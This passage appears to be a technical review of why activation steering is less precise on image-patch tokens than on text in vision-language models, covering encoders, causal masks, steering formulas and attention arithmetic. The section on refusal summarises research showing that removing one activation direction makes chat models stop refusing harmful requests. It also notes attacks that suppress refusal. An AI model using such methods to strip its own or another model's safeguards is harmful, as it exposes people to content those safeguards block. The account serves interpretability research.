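# Why image-patch tokens make vision-language models harder to steer precisely than text models

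## How an image enters a language model and what steering changes

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Most such models combine a large language model, of the kind behind text chatbots, with a smaller network that turns an image into vectors the language model can process. Steering changes what a model writes by editing its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers developed the method on text, where a concept often sits at one or a few token positions (a token is a word or a piece of one). An image reaches the language model as hundreds of vectors, each representing one small square of the image, and information about an object may be spread across many of them. When steering is less precise on an image than on a sentence, this spread is an obvious possible cause, but there are others,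 and telling them apart requires knowing how the image enters the model.

A user gives a vision-language model a photograph of a cat asleep on a sofa and asks what it shows. The model answers that a cat is lying on a sofa. The person steering the model wants it to report a dog on a sofa instead.

### From photograph to image tokens

LLaVA-1.5 is small and dated next to current systems, but it remains a standard model for this research because its design is simple. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes its three parts: a vision encoder called CLIP, a projector, and the language model Vicuna, in a 7- or 13-billion-parameter version.

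The encoder divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. If the cat fills a block eight patches wide and six high, it covers 48 patches, a twelfth of the image, and the other 528 show sofa, wall and floor.

CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar vectors. Its image encoder turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, of which there are 24 according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). In each layer, attention lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at others. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that attention in the encoder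 runs in both directions, so every patch can take in information from every other patch. The vector for a patch of cushion beside a cat may therefore hold information about the cat by the time it leaves the encoder, even if the patch shows no part of the cat.

CLIP has an extra position, the class token, whose final vector is meant to summarize the whole image and is usually used to classify it. LLaVA-1.5 drops this token, so the language model never receives the summary. In the default setting, the code of vLLM, a program for running such models, subtracts one from the encoder's token count, leaving 576 vectors for the language model instead of 577. The model also takes its features from the encoder's second-to-last layer by default, according to Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation.

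The projector, a small two-layer network, then maps each encoder vector into the space where the language model keeps its word vectors. In the 13-billion-parameter version, this lengthens each vector from 1,024 numbers to 5,120 (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). The projector handles each vector separately, so 576 vectors become 576 image tokens and no information moves between patches. The original LLaVA used a single matrix instead. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes first training that matrix alone on about 595,000 image-caption pairs, with the encoder and the language model frozen, and compares this step to training a visual tokenizer for the language model. The comparison is limited, because image tokens don't correspond to words. Neo and colleagues point out that decoding the projector's output through the vocabulary gives nothing meaningful, so the language model's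 own layers have to convert it into a meaningful form.

Prompts usually put the image before the question, as in the format Hugging Face gives for the user's turn. When the question is short, the image takes up more than nine tenths of the input positions.

Newer models vary the scheme. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that compresses each two-by-two block of encoder features into one token and also injects features from several encoder layers into the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) specifies that these extra features are added to the outputs of the language model's first three layers. Editing the image features only at the model's input therefore leaves the ones added later unchanged. Other models take in the image through separate cross-attention layers or learn from images and text together from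 the start.

### What an image token can read

Inside the language model, every position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds to it. For position i at layer l, Neo and colleagues write this as

h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + f_i(l)

where a is what attention brings in from other positions and f is the output of a feed-forward network that works on position i alone. Because layers add and do not overwrite, a direction that someone inserts at layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 20, unless the layers in between have written something against it. Steering depends on this.

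Unlike CLIP, the language model uses a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The mask adds minus infinity to the attention score of every later position, so the softmax function, which turns scores into weights, gives those positions a weight of zero.

When an image precedes its question, the image tokens cannot attend to the question. Their activations are exactly the same at every layer whether the question is "What animal is this?" or "What colour is the sofa?", so the model cannot mark the cat's patches as relevant to the first question. It can only make that selection at the text positions. The causal mask also imposes an order on the patches, so one in the top left corner can attend to almost no other patch, while the one in the bottom right can attend to them all. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) describes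 this as a conflict with the encoder, which has no such order.

The model predicts the next word using only the final vector at the last position and discards the final vectors at the image positions. An edit to an image token can therefore affect the answer only if a later position attends to that token in a layer above the edit, whereas an edit at the last text position can affect the answer directly.

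None of this holds for every model or every prompt. When Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA, they randomly placed the image before or after the first question, so the order is partly a convention. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put the text first in two newer models, Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL3. They trained a linear classifier on the image tokens of single objects to tell whether the prompt's question was about that object. On a spatial-relations task, its accuracy rose from chance in the early layers to a peak in the middle and late ones. With prompts that set no task, it stayed at chance, even when the prompt described every object in the picture. PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model, applies no causal mask to the image or question, and *PaliGemma* (2024) reports clearly worse results for versions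 that kept the mask on the image tokens. The representation at the cat's patches can therefore depend on the layout of the prompt, and a steering vector measured with the picture first may not suit the same model with the question first.

### The steering formula

Most of the steering that matters here comes down to one line, which the person steering applies at a chosen layer:

h_i ← h_i + αv, for every position i in S

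Here v is the steering vector, a direction in the residual stream; α is the steering strength; and S is the set of positions to change. The intervention site is the layer together with S.

The usual recipe for v is subtraction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) ran a model on two prompts, one with the wanted property and one with its opposite (love and hate, say), and took the difference between the activations. A single pair is noisy. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over a dataset D of pairs:

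v = (1/|D|) · Σ [ a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋) ]

Each pair consists of two prompts that ask the same multiple-choice question p but end in different answer letters, c₊ for the desired behaviour and c₋ for its opposite, and a is the activation at that letter's position. The prompts differ in only one token, so nearly everything else cancels when their activations are subtracted. *OPIUM* (2026) still starts from a vector of this kind, but it takes the activations at the final token of the prompt.

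A photograph has no answer letter. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, who worked on LLaVA-NeXT, a successor of LLaVA-1.5, solved this by averaging twice. For each picture they took the mean activation over all N image positions, and then the mean of those over all pictures of a class. For the cat and the dog this gives

v = mean over dog pictures of (1/N) Σ h_i − mean over cat pictures of (1/N) Σ h_i

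The vector doesn't record where the dogs were in the pictures. It also includes other differences between the dog and cat pictures. If the dogs mostly stand on lawns and the cats mostly lie on furniture, the vector partly represents the presence of a lawn and the absence of a sofa. Panickssery and colleagues could change one letter and hold everything else fixed, but two collections of photographs can't be matched that closely. These background differences could make image steering less precise even in a model that kept each object at a single position. They are therefore an alternative to the explanation that objects are spread across positions, and any comparison between text and image steering has to account for them.

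The choice of S varies between studies. Panickssery and colleagues add v at every position after the user's prompt, and *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) notes that steering in text often covers all generated tokens. *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025) does the same in LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal model, without changing the image tokens. It uses a small extra network to predict a vector for each input. Rajaram and colleagues add v to all image tokens. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes only selected patches, subtracting a multiple of a concept's direction to remove an object or adding a multiple of another concept's direction to replace it. For the sofa photograph, S could therefore be the words of the answer, all 576 image tokens, or the 48 that cover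 the cat.

### Tools for finding where a concept sits

Choosing S well requires knowing which positions matter, and researchers have a handful of methods for finding out.

The logit lens applies the output layer to an activation from the middle of the model to see which word the activation is closest to. At one of the cat's patches, in a late enough layer, the closest word might be "cat".

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature has its own direction. Kravets and colleagues explain that the dictionary typically has 10 to 100 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features. If one feature stands for dogs, its direction can serve as v.

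Ablation replaces activations with zeros or an average to see what the model can no longer do. Rajaram and colleagues used zeros, while Neo and colleagues used the average over image tokens from 50,000 pictures. They chose the average because image tokens are much larger in magnitude than text tokens, and an average keeps the input closer to what the model normally receives.

In activation patching, the experimenter copies activations from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output follows. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses three runs: a clean one, one with heavy random noise on all image tokens, and a noisy one in which a single component is restored to its clean value. It scores each run by the gap between the model's preference for the right answer and its preference for the wrong one. A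 component's effect is how much of that gap returns when the component is restored. The copied activations can also come from a run on another image, such as a picture of a dog.

Attention knockout tests whether information takes a particular route through the model. The experimenter sets chosen entries of the attention mask to minus infinity so that, for example, the last text position cannot attend to the cat's patches in layers 15 to 24. If the model still answers "cat", the information either took another route or arrived in other layers.

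The logit lens and the SAE show what an activation contains, but not whether the model uses it. A direction that can be read from an activation may have no effect on the answer. Ablation, patching and knockout change the computation, so they provide evidence about what the model uses.

### Two meanings of "distributed"

Researchers call a representation "distributed" in two senses. Neither implies the other, but they are easy to confuse in arguments about images. A concept can be spread over directions within one vector, so that no single direction captures it. It can also be spread over positions, so that many tokens each hold all or part of it.

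ImageNet classes, the object categories of a standard image collection, seem to be represented by few directions. Rajaram and colleagues found that one vector per pair of classes could steer LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions, and that a combination of only 20 SAE features, from a dictionary of about 32,000, kept most of the vector's effect. They computed that vector by averaging over every image position and added it back at every image position, so the result is good evidence that "dog" has a fairly clean direction but doesn't show whether the direction is needed at five positions or five hundred. By contrast, they cite days of the week as information that text models appear to encode nonlinearly, with no single direction for the concept, even though the word "Tuesday" takes up very little of a sentence.

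*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) tests position and direction separately in experiments on spatial relations in ten vision-language models. Its interventions act on the word in the question that names the object. Injecting the correct spatial direction at that word changed answers. Injecting the same direction at a different content word had almost no effect, and the same was true of injecting a perpendicular direction of equal size at the correct word. In both cases, the measure of changed answers stayed within 0.03 of zero, about a tenth of the main effect or less. An intervention can therefore fail even with a perfect v if S is wrong. Better SAEs may supply a purer dog direction, but they do not determine which of the 576 positions should receive it.

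### What counts as targeted

An intervention is targeted if it changes the intended concept only in the intended object and leaves the rest of the answer intact. If the goal is to change the cat on the sofa to a dog, the description should be fluent, have a dog on the sofa, keep a second cat on the rug as a cat, and still mention the sofa, the rug and the window.

Experimenters almost always check the first condition, since that is how they know whether steering worked. They often check the rest of the answer too, but these checks vary in what they would catch. Panickssery and colleagues tested their steered text models for damage to overall ability, using ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Parekh and colleagues require steered responses to stay coherent and relevant to the input. Rajaram and colleagues had a language model rate each answer for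 coherence and for how far it had moved towards the new class. They note that a flawless description of a picture of the target class would earn full marks on both, so a model that reported a dog in a kennel and no sofa could score perfectly. These ratings suit their question, which was whether the class direction has any causal effect, but they cannot show whether the change stayed inside one object.

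Du and colleagues built a test of whether changing one object in an image also affects the model's answers about another. They took 64 photographs with two separate objects each, recoloured one object at a time from red to blue, and fed the model features from the altered picture. They then asked the model about the edited object and, as a control, about the other one. Their selectivity score is the target answer's shift towards "blue" minus the control answer's shift. A positive score means only that the target answer shifted more, so they report both shifts. They also warn that the image tokens overlapping an object's box can carry information from outside the box, because the encoder has already mixed the patches. Restricting S to the cat's 48 patches therefore doesn't guarantee that the change affects only the cat.

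Their design has a weakness, which they acknowledge. In 74 of the 128 photograph edits, the control object was already blue, so the correct control answer matched the steered one. A model that had started answering "blue" to everything would have passed those controls on its answers, and only the underlying probabilities could have revealed the shift. For the cat on the sofa, a second cat in the room is a better control than a dog.

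## Where concepts sit in text, and how precise text steering is

In the sentence "The cat is asleep on the sofa", one word names the cat, so an experimenter who wants to change the cat knows which position to try first. This makes text the obvious baseline for image steering, but the precision of text steering is easy to overrate. Although some concepts in a text model depend heavily on one or two positions, most text steering doesn't single out those positions, and much of it is imprecise.

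### Two sites for one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should continue with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with a clean, a noisy and a restored run. The noise falls only on the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", and the restored part is the activation at one layer of one token. Its indirect effect is the probability it brings back:

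IE = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. Restoration also had a strong effect at the prompt's final token in the last layers, as expected, since the model predicts from there. At the subject's last token, most of the effect came through the feed-forward networks. Restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

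If the model retrieves the fact at the early site, changing what it retrieves there should change the fact and little else. Meng and colleagues tested this by rewriting the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the subject's last token would retrieve a new answer, such as Paris as the location of the Space Needle. On 10,000 facts from a standard editing test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. On a harder set of false statements, the edits carried over to rephrased prompts and stayed specific to the subject, while earlier methods had not achieved both. This method permanently changes the weights, so it isn't steering, but it is targeted in the same sense as the edit wanted for the sofa photograph.

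Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how the fact gets from the early site to the late one in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. In the early layers, feed-forward networks add information associated with the subject to the representation of its last token. When the researchers decoded that representation in the upper layers with the logit lens, nearly half of the 50 top-scoring words were related to the subject. For Iron Man, they included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Zeroing ten consecutive early feed-forward outputs at that token cut the share of related words by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%.

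In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the words "is owned by" specify which fact about the company to retrieve. This information reaches the final token first, and in later layers the final token attends to the subject and extracts the matching attribute, "Apple". Attention knockout experiments showed this order, because blocking the final token from attending to the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45%, while blocking it from attending to the subject, in somewhat later layers, lowered it by up to 60%. The final token also selects the answer from many candidates. Among the words decoded from the subject's position, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, but it ranked first among those decoded from the attention output at the final token. An edit at the subject can therefore affect the answers to many questions about it, whereas a late edit at the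 final token acts after the model has picked out one attribute.

The causal mask may partly explain why the early site is at the last token of a name, since that token is the only one that can attend to all the others, but it can't be the only reason. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Such models normally have no causal mask, yet the paper still found an early site at the subject's last token and a late one at the answer.

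Even facts don't sit entirely at two positions. In GPT-2, attention extracted the right answer at the final token for 68.2% of the prompts, but this fell to 44.4% when Geva and colleagues let the final token attend only to itself and the subject's last token. The mechanism also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward networks in GPT-based models but found that Qwen-based models rely more on attention. Qwen's vision-language models are common subjects of image research. Facts can also be changed by editing weights outside the locations that tracing identifies, according to a 2023 result by Peter Hase and others that Geva and colleagues cite.

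### One refusal direction, many positions

Refusing a request has no word of its own in the prompt, unlike a fact about the Space Needle, whose subject has its own tokens. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the template tokens between the instruction and the answer. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. They kept the one resulting vector that best controlled refusal on other instructions while changing little else.

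Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. Removing the component along that vector from each activation made the models stop refusing harmful requests. This removal seemed to have small side effects. Scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points in the largest model of each family. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores on it fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five of those models.

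Arditi and colleagues took the vector from one position, but they added it at every position in one layer and removed it at every position in every layer. Their experiments are strong evidence that one direction is enough to control refusal, but they provide little evidence about how many positions need to be changed. Rajaram and colleagues added their dog vector to all image tokens, so their experiment also provides little evidence about how many tokens need it.

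The position a vector is extracted from can also determine which concept it represents. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and others extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some attacks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. But steering along different directions can have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing requests the model should refuse and refusing requests it should answer.

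### Which tokens receive the vector

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four common choices of S, the set of steered positions, and uses a different maximum strength for each:

| Positions steered | Maximum strength, Gemma | Maximum strength, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
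| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

These values are the tops of the ranges tested, not the best settings, but they show that α means little without S. In LLaMA, the top of the range was 16 times higher for the last prompt token than for all prompt tokens. Likewise, an equal α does not make a vector added to 576 image tokens comparable to a vector added to one word.

The effect of a prompt on each token suggests where a change matters. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treated an instruction in the prompt as a kind of steering. They had a model write an answer under an instruction, such as to be sycophantic, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The size of the difference at each token measures how strongly the prompt intervened there. In Llama-3.2-3B, the difference was large at sentence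 markers and where the answer could have turned towards or away from sycophancy, and close to zero at many other tokens.

Steering with the same α at every token does not reproduce this pattern, so Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength depend on the activation:

h_i ← h_i + αλ(h_i)v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The values of w, b and v are learned in training. The researchers steered one layer towards traits such as sycophancy, and compared methods at the point where steered answers were as coherent as answers obtained by prompting. Varying the strength by token, rather than keeping it uniform, raised the trait score from 57.4 to 66.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 50.1 to 74.7 in Llama-3.1-8B. When they steered every layer, most of this advantage disappeared, and uniform strength did slightly better in the smaller model (95.8 against 92.5). They suggest that later layers redirect uniform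 steering towards the relevant tokens.

The best token for steering a concept may not be the one where the concept is easiest to read. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and trained classifiers to predict, from the question alone, which letter would hold the correct answer. Predictions were generally best at the question's final token, but steering worked better at the penultimate token. On 200 questions for which Llama-3.2-3B had put the answer at A, edits at the penultimate token moved it to B in over 22% of cases, compared with 16 to 17% for the best edits at the final token. That gap is only about ten questions, so stronger evidence is that the penultimate token gave steadier results across layers. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the final token is usually a question mark, whose activation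 varies little with the content of the question.

For other behaviours, which tokens are steered hardly seems to matter. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with probability p. In Llama-3.1-8B, p = 0.5 achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering every token. Making the text fearful or sad required steering more tokens, with p = 0.7 achieving over 75% of the full effect. Steering fewer tokens also did less damage. In Gemma-2 2B, repetition and perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model) both rose with the share of steered tokens.

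A toxic or fearful tone can show in almost any word, and each steered token influences the ones after it, so steering many different subsets of tokens will work. The letter of an answer depends on a single choice, as does whether the animal on the sofa is a cat. The coin-flip results therefore don't show that steering a random half of the image tokens would work as well as steering the cat's patches.

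Eshraghi and colleagues did not test whether a well-chosen half would beat a random one. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) sets up that kind of comparison for the same behaviours. It varies only the choice of tokens, keeping the direction, layer, strength per token and overall budget fixed. The image equivalent would compare steering the 48 patches on the cat with steering 48 patches elsewhere.

Steering more positions also has a theoretical drawback. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) analyzes when adding one displacement to a chosen set of tokens in an attention layer can match the effect of a longer prompt. For a single activation h, some displacement gives an exact match. The same displacement still gives a match for a later activation h′ if the difference h′ − h, once the layer has turned it into a query, is orthogonal to a certain set of key directions. Steering more tokens can add directions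 to that set, leaving fewer activations for which the match holds.

### How imprecise text steering is

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on 500 concepts in each setting, using the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low rating pulls it down sharply. For each concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

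Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. Difference-in-means vectors, which are built the same way as the cat and dog vector, scored 0.239, and SAE features scored 0.165. But difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting a concept in a passage, scoring 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So even in text, a direction that detects a concept very well can be poor at controlling it. Raising the steering strength lowered the instruction-following score for every steering method.

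Better methods have since narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled text to select SAE features and tuned each feature's strength separately. This brought SAE steering close to LoRA, a light form of finetuning, though still below prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte's token-specific method, applied at every layer, scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger, against 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. On the smaller model, the answers also became noticeably less relevant.

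AxBench rates only the answer to the instruction, so a method can score well and still disturb other behaviour. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also measures side effects on language quality, task performance, and safety and reliability. Under the benchmark's default weighting, any activation method that moved the target further than prompting also had larger side effects on both models tested. The intended effects and the side effects generally both grew with steering strength. *SteeringSafety* (2025) calls such side effects entanglement and measures them across nine aspects of safety, including refusal, hallucination and bias.

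A side effect shows up in a test only if the prompts allow that behaviour to appear. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) therefore tries each steering direction on six sets of prompts. It measures how quickly each of 67 behaviours changes as the steered behaviour gets stronger, and collects the slopes in a matrix.

Steering also works better for some kinds of concepts than others. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) raised a model's hallucination score by 60 points but often failed to impose rules of form, such as starting every sentence with a vowel. Unlike hallucination, which is a general tendency, the vowel rule has to hold at exact places in the text. Ten examples were enough to find a usable steering vector, but a hundred or more made the vector less noisy and allowed stronger steering before the answers lost coherence.

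Some of the damage comes from the vector itself, regardless of how many positions are steered. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) steered one attention head of LLaMA2-7B to improve its answers to yes-or-no questions. Steering all 128 dimensions of the head's output raised accuracy from 70.5% to 73.7%, while steering just one raised it to 74.5%. They found that dimension by trying one in four, so its small lead may be partly luck. But steering some other dimensions lowered accuracy, which supports their view that a whole vector mixes helpful changes with harmful ones.

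Text steering is therefore a modest standard for image steering to meet. Most of these tests are also easier than the sofa task, because they measure only whether a topic or tone appears somewhere in an answer. Changing one cat on the sofa to a dog while leaving a second cat unchanged is closer to Meng and colleagues' edits of single facts, so a poor result on that task does not by itself show that images are harder to steer than text.

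### What a sentence provides that a photograph does not

The clearest advantage of text is that it is easier to find which tokens to edit. Meng and colleagues could add noise to exactly the tokens of "The Space Needle" and restore the last one because where the name begins and ends is visible in the prompt. In a photograph of a cat on a sofa, a person or another model has to outline the cat first, and the patches along its edge contain parts of both the cat and the sofa. Even a perfect outline may miss information that the vision encoder has moved to other patches.

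A name also occupies few positions. "Pietro Mennea", an example from Geva and colleagues, splits into four tokens, so an experimenter could test each token and every combination of them in 15 tests. The cat's 48 patches have more than 280 trillion combinations. The cat also has no obvious counterpart to the last token of a name. Its last patch in reading order may show a paw and some cushion, and the encoder gives that patch no more access to information about the whole cat than any other patch has.

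Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, describe the search for the best subset of token positions to steer as combinatorial and largely heuristic, even in text. They avoid this search by steering only the final token, at every layer. A vision-language model also has a final text token, and activation patching can test how much of the image's content has reached it. But an edit to that token in the later layers may come too late to change one cat without changing the other.

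## What theory predicts when a concept is spread over hundreds of tokens

The effect of editing an image token depends on how much attention later positions give it. The arithmetic below shows how this affects the choice of S, the set of steered positions. It uses round attention weights for illustration, and measured values often differ.

### How much of the vector reaches a word

Each layer of the language model has many attention heads, which work in parallel. For a text position after the image, a head gives a weight a_i to that position and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head then adds this to the text position's residual stream:

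o = Σ a_i W_OV h_i

The matrix W_OV, fixed after training, determines what the head copies from a position and in what form. If the person steering adds αv at every position in S, and the weights stay the same, the head's output changes by

Δo = α (Σ_{i∈S} a_i) W_OV v

The effect is proportional to the total attention on S. Suppose one head gives the 576 image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 a combined weight of 0.4, and the object to be changed covers 13 patches, about the average in Neo and colleagues' test images. The table gives the factor multiplying W_OV v when the head spreads its image attention equally and when it puts half of that attention on the object.

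| Positions steered | Equal attention | Half on the object |
|---|---|---|
| One patch of the object | 0.0007α | 0.015α |
| All 13 patches of the object | 0.009α | 0.2α |
| 13 patches elsewhere | 0.009α | 0.005α |
| All 576 patches | 0.4α | 0.4α |

If every patch receives equal attention, steering only the object's patches has 1/44 of the effect of steering the whole image. According to the formula, the steering strength would have to be 44 times as high to make up the difference. If half of the attention falls on the object, the strength would only have to be twice as high.

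Steering all 576 tokens gives 0.4α in both cases, however the head divides its attention within the image. This makes whole-image steering easy to get working but imprecise. Suppose the model then describes a lamp, and the head puts half of its image attention on the lamp's patches. Whole-image steering still adds 0.4α of the dog vector at the word "lamp", while steering only the cat's patches adds about 0.005α if the cat covers 13 patches. Steering one object's patches is more selective because its effect depends on how much the head attends to that object. On this account, the imprecision comes from steering all the positions alike, and spreading information over many positions need not cause it.

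Some heads do concentrate on objects. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models a phrase naming an object and added up each head's attention from the phrase's last token to the image. Most heads attended little to the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cut-off between heads that attended to the image and the rest was a share of only 0.24. But a few heads consistently focused on the named object, and the attention maps of just three located it about as well as models finetuned for the task. The right-hand column describes these heads better than the left-hand one.

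A share of 0.4 is high for an average over heads. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti et al., 2026) measured attention from the answer position of Qwen3-VL-8B. The image's share peaked at 0.094 when the question followed the image and at 0.237 when the question came first. Long prompts reduce the share further. With 32,000 tokens of context, the image's share was between 0.036 and 0.051 in the three models in *Keep Images in Sight* (2026). At 0.04, the effect of steering every image token would be a tenth of the value in the table, so a steering strength that works on a short prompt may be too weak late in a long conversation.

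In other models, a single token gets much of the attention. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) studied Chameleon, a model trained on images and text together from the start. In layers 2 to 6, 40 to 50% of the attention from text to the image part of the prompt went to the end-of-image token. If the image part's combined share of attention were again 0.4, steering that one token would contribute 0.16α to 0.2α, over 200 times as much as steering one patch under equal attention.

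The formula depends on more than attention. If W_OV v is close to zero, a head can attend strongly to the object and still pass on almost none of v. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that a head's attention to the image did not reliably predict its contribution to naming the main object. The effect was also spread across many heads. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of it. The full effect of steering is therefore a sum over many heads and layers, and the attention weight in one head predicts it poorly.

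The answer position may not need to attend to the image directly. When Abhinandan and colleagues blocked attention from the answer position to the image in every layer, accuracy on 250 pairs of yes-or-no questions did not change if the question came last, but fell by 9.6 points if it came first. When the question comes last, its tokens can attend to the image and pass the information on. Each step then scales the vector down. If the question's tokens give 0.4 of their attention to the image and the answer position gives 0.15 of its attention to those tokens, only 0.06α arrives by this route, before any changes from the layers in between.

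### How steering shifts attention

The analysis so far has used fixed attention weights, but steering image tokens changes those weights too. An attention head scores each position by comparing that position's key vector with the query vector at the reading position. Adding αv to an image token shifts its key, which changes its score by δ. In the simplest case, δ is the same for every steered token.

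Softmax sets the weights by the differences between scores, so a shift that applies to every position has no effect. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, proved the corresponding result for text models. Adding one vector to all keys leaves attention unchanged, whereas adding one to all values (the part of each activation that a head copies) changes the head's output by the full vector. Steering only the image tokens is different, because the text tokens keep their old scores. If the image's share of attention was A, it becomes

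A′ = Ae^δ / (Ae^δ + 1 − A)

For A = 0.4 and δ = 1, the image's share of attention rises to 0.64 and the text's share falls to 0.36. Every image token's weight grows by the same factor, so tokens showing the cat gain no more than tokens showing the wall behind it. Vectors for different concepts, such as "dog" and "rain", would shift attention equally if they had the same δ. With δ = −1, the image's share would fall to 0.20, so a vector meant to strengthen a visual concept could make the model attend less to the picture. Small shares change more in proportion, so the peak share of 0.094 in Qwen3-VL-8B would more than double to 0.22 at δ = 1.

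Steering only the object's patches moves attention towards the object. If those patches start with a 0.2 share of attention, their share rises to 0.40 at δ = 1, while that of the rest of the image falls from 0.2 to 0.15. This shift helps the edit, though it still takes attention from the text.

Such shifts can change answers without any concept vector. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, increased the attention that text tokens paid to the relevant object. This corrected 25.2% of wrong answers when a probe had found evidence for the right answer in the image tokens, and 12% when it had not. So when whole-image steering improves a model's answers about a picture, part of the gain may come from closer attention to the picture in general. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with an unrelated vector that has the same δ.

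In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal in three text models and found that holding all attention weights at their unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% on average. This suggests that the shift in attention was minor in those models, but it doesn't show that attention would stay the same if the image tokens moved and the text tokens didn't. They steered every token, and in that case the shift in the keys largely cancels. They also tested only one concept, at one layer per model.

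Removing parts of the steering vector may limit the damage. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steered the queries of text models, which affects the output only by redirecting attention. Before steering, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens held 80% of the attention, and steering drew attention away from them. Removing the parts of the vector that did this most reduced the harm to other abilities to between a seventh and a fifth of its original level, while keeping over 95% of the steering effect. A version for image tokens would remove the parts of v that raise or lower their scores relative to the text.

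### Dilution when the vector is an average

The choice of positions also matters when researchers compute v. Rajaram and colleagues averaged over every image position. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) averages over all token positions, including text, to find the direction from ordinary pictures, such as a yellow banana, to altered versions, such as a blue one.

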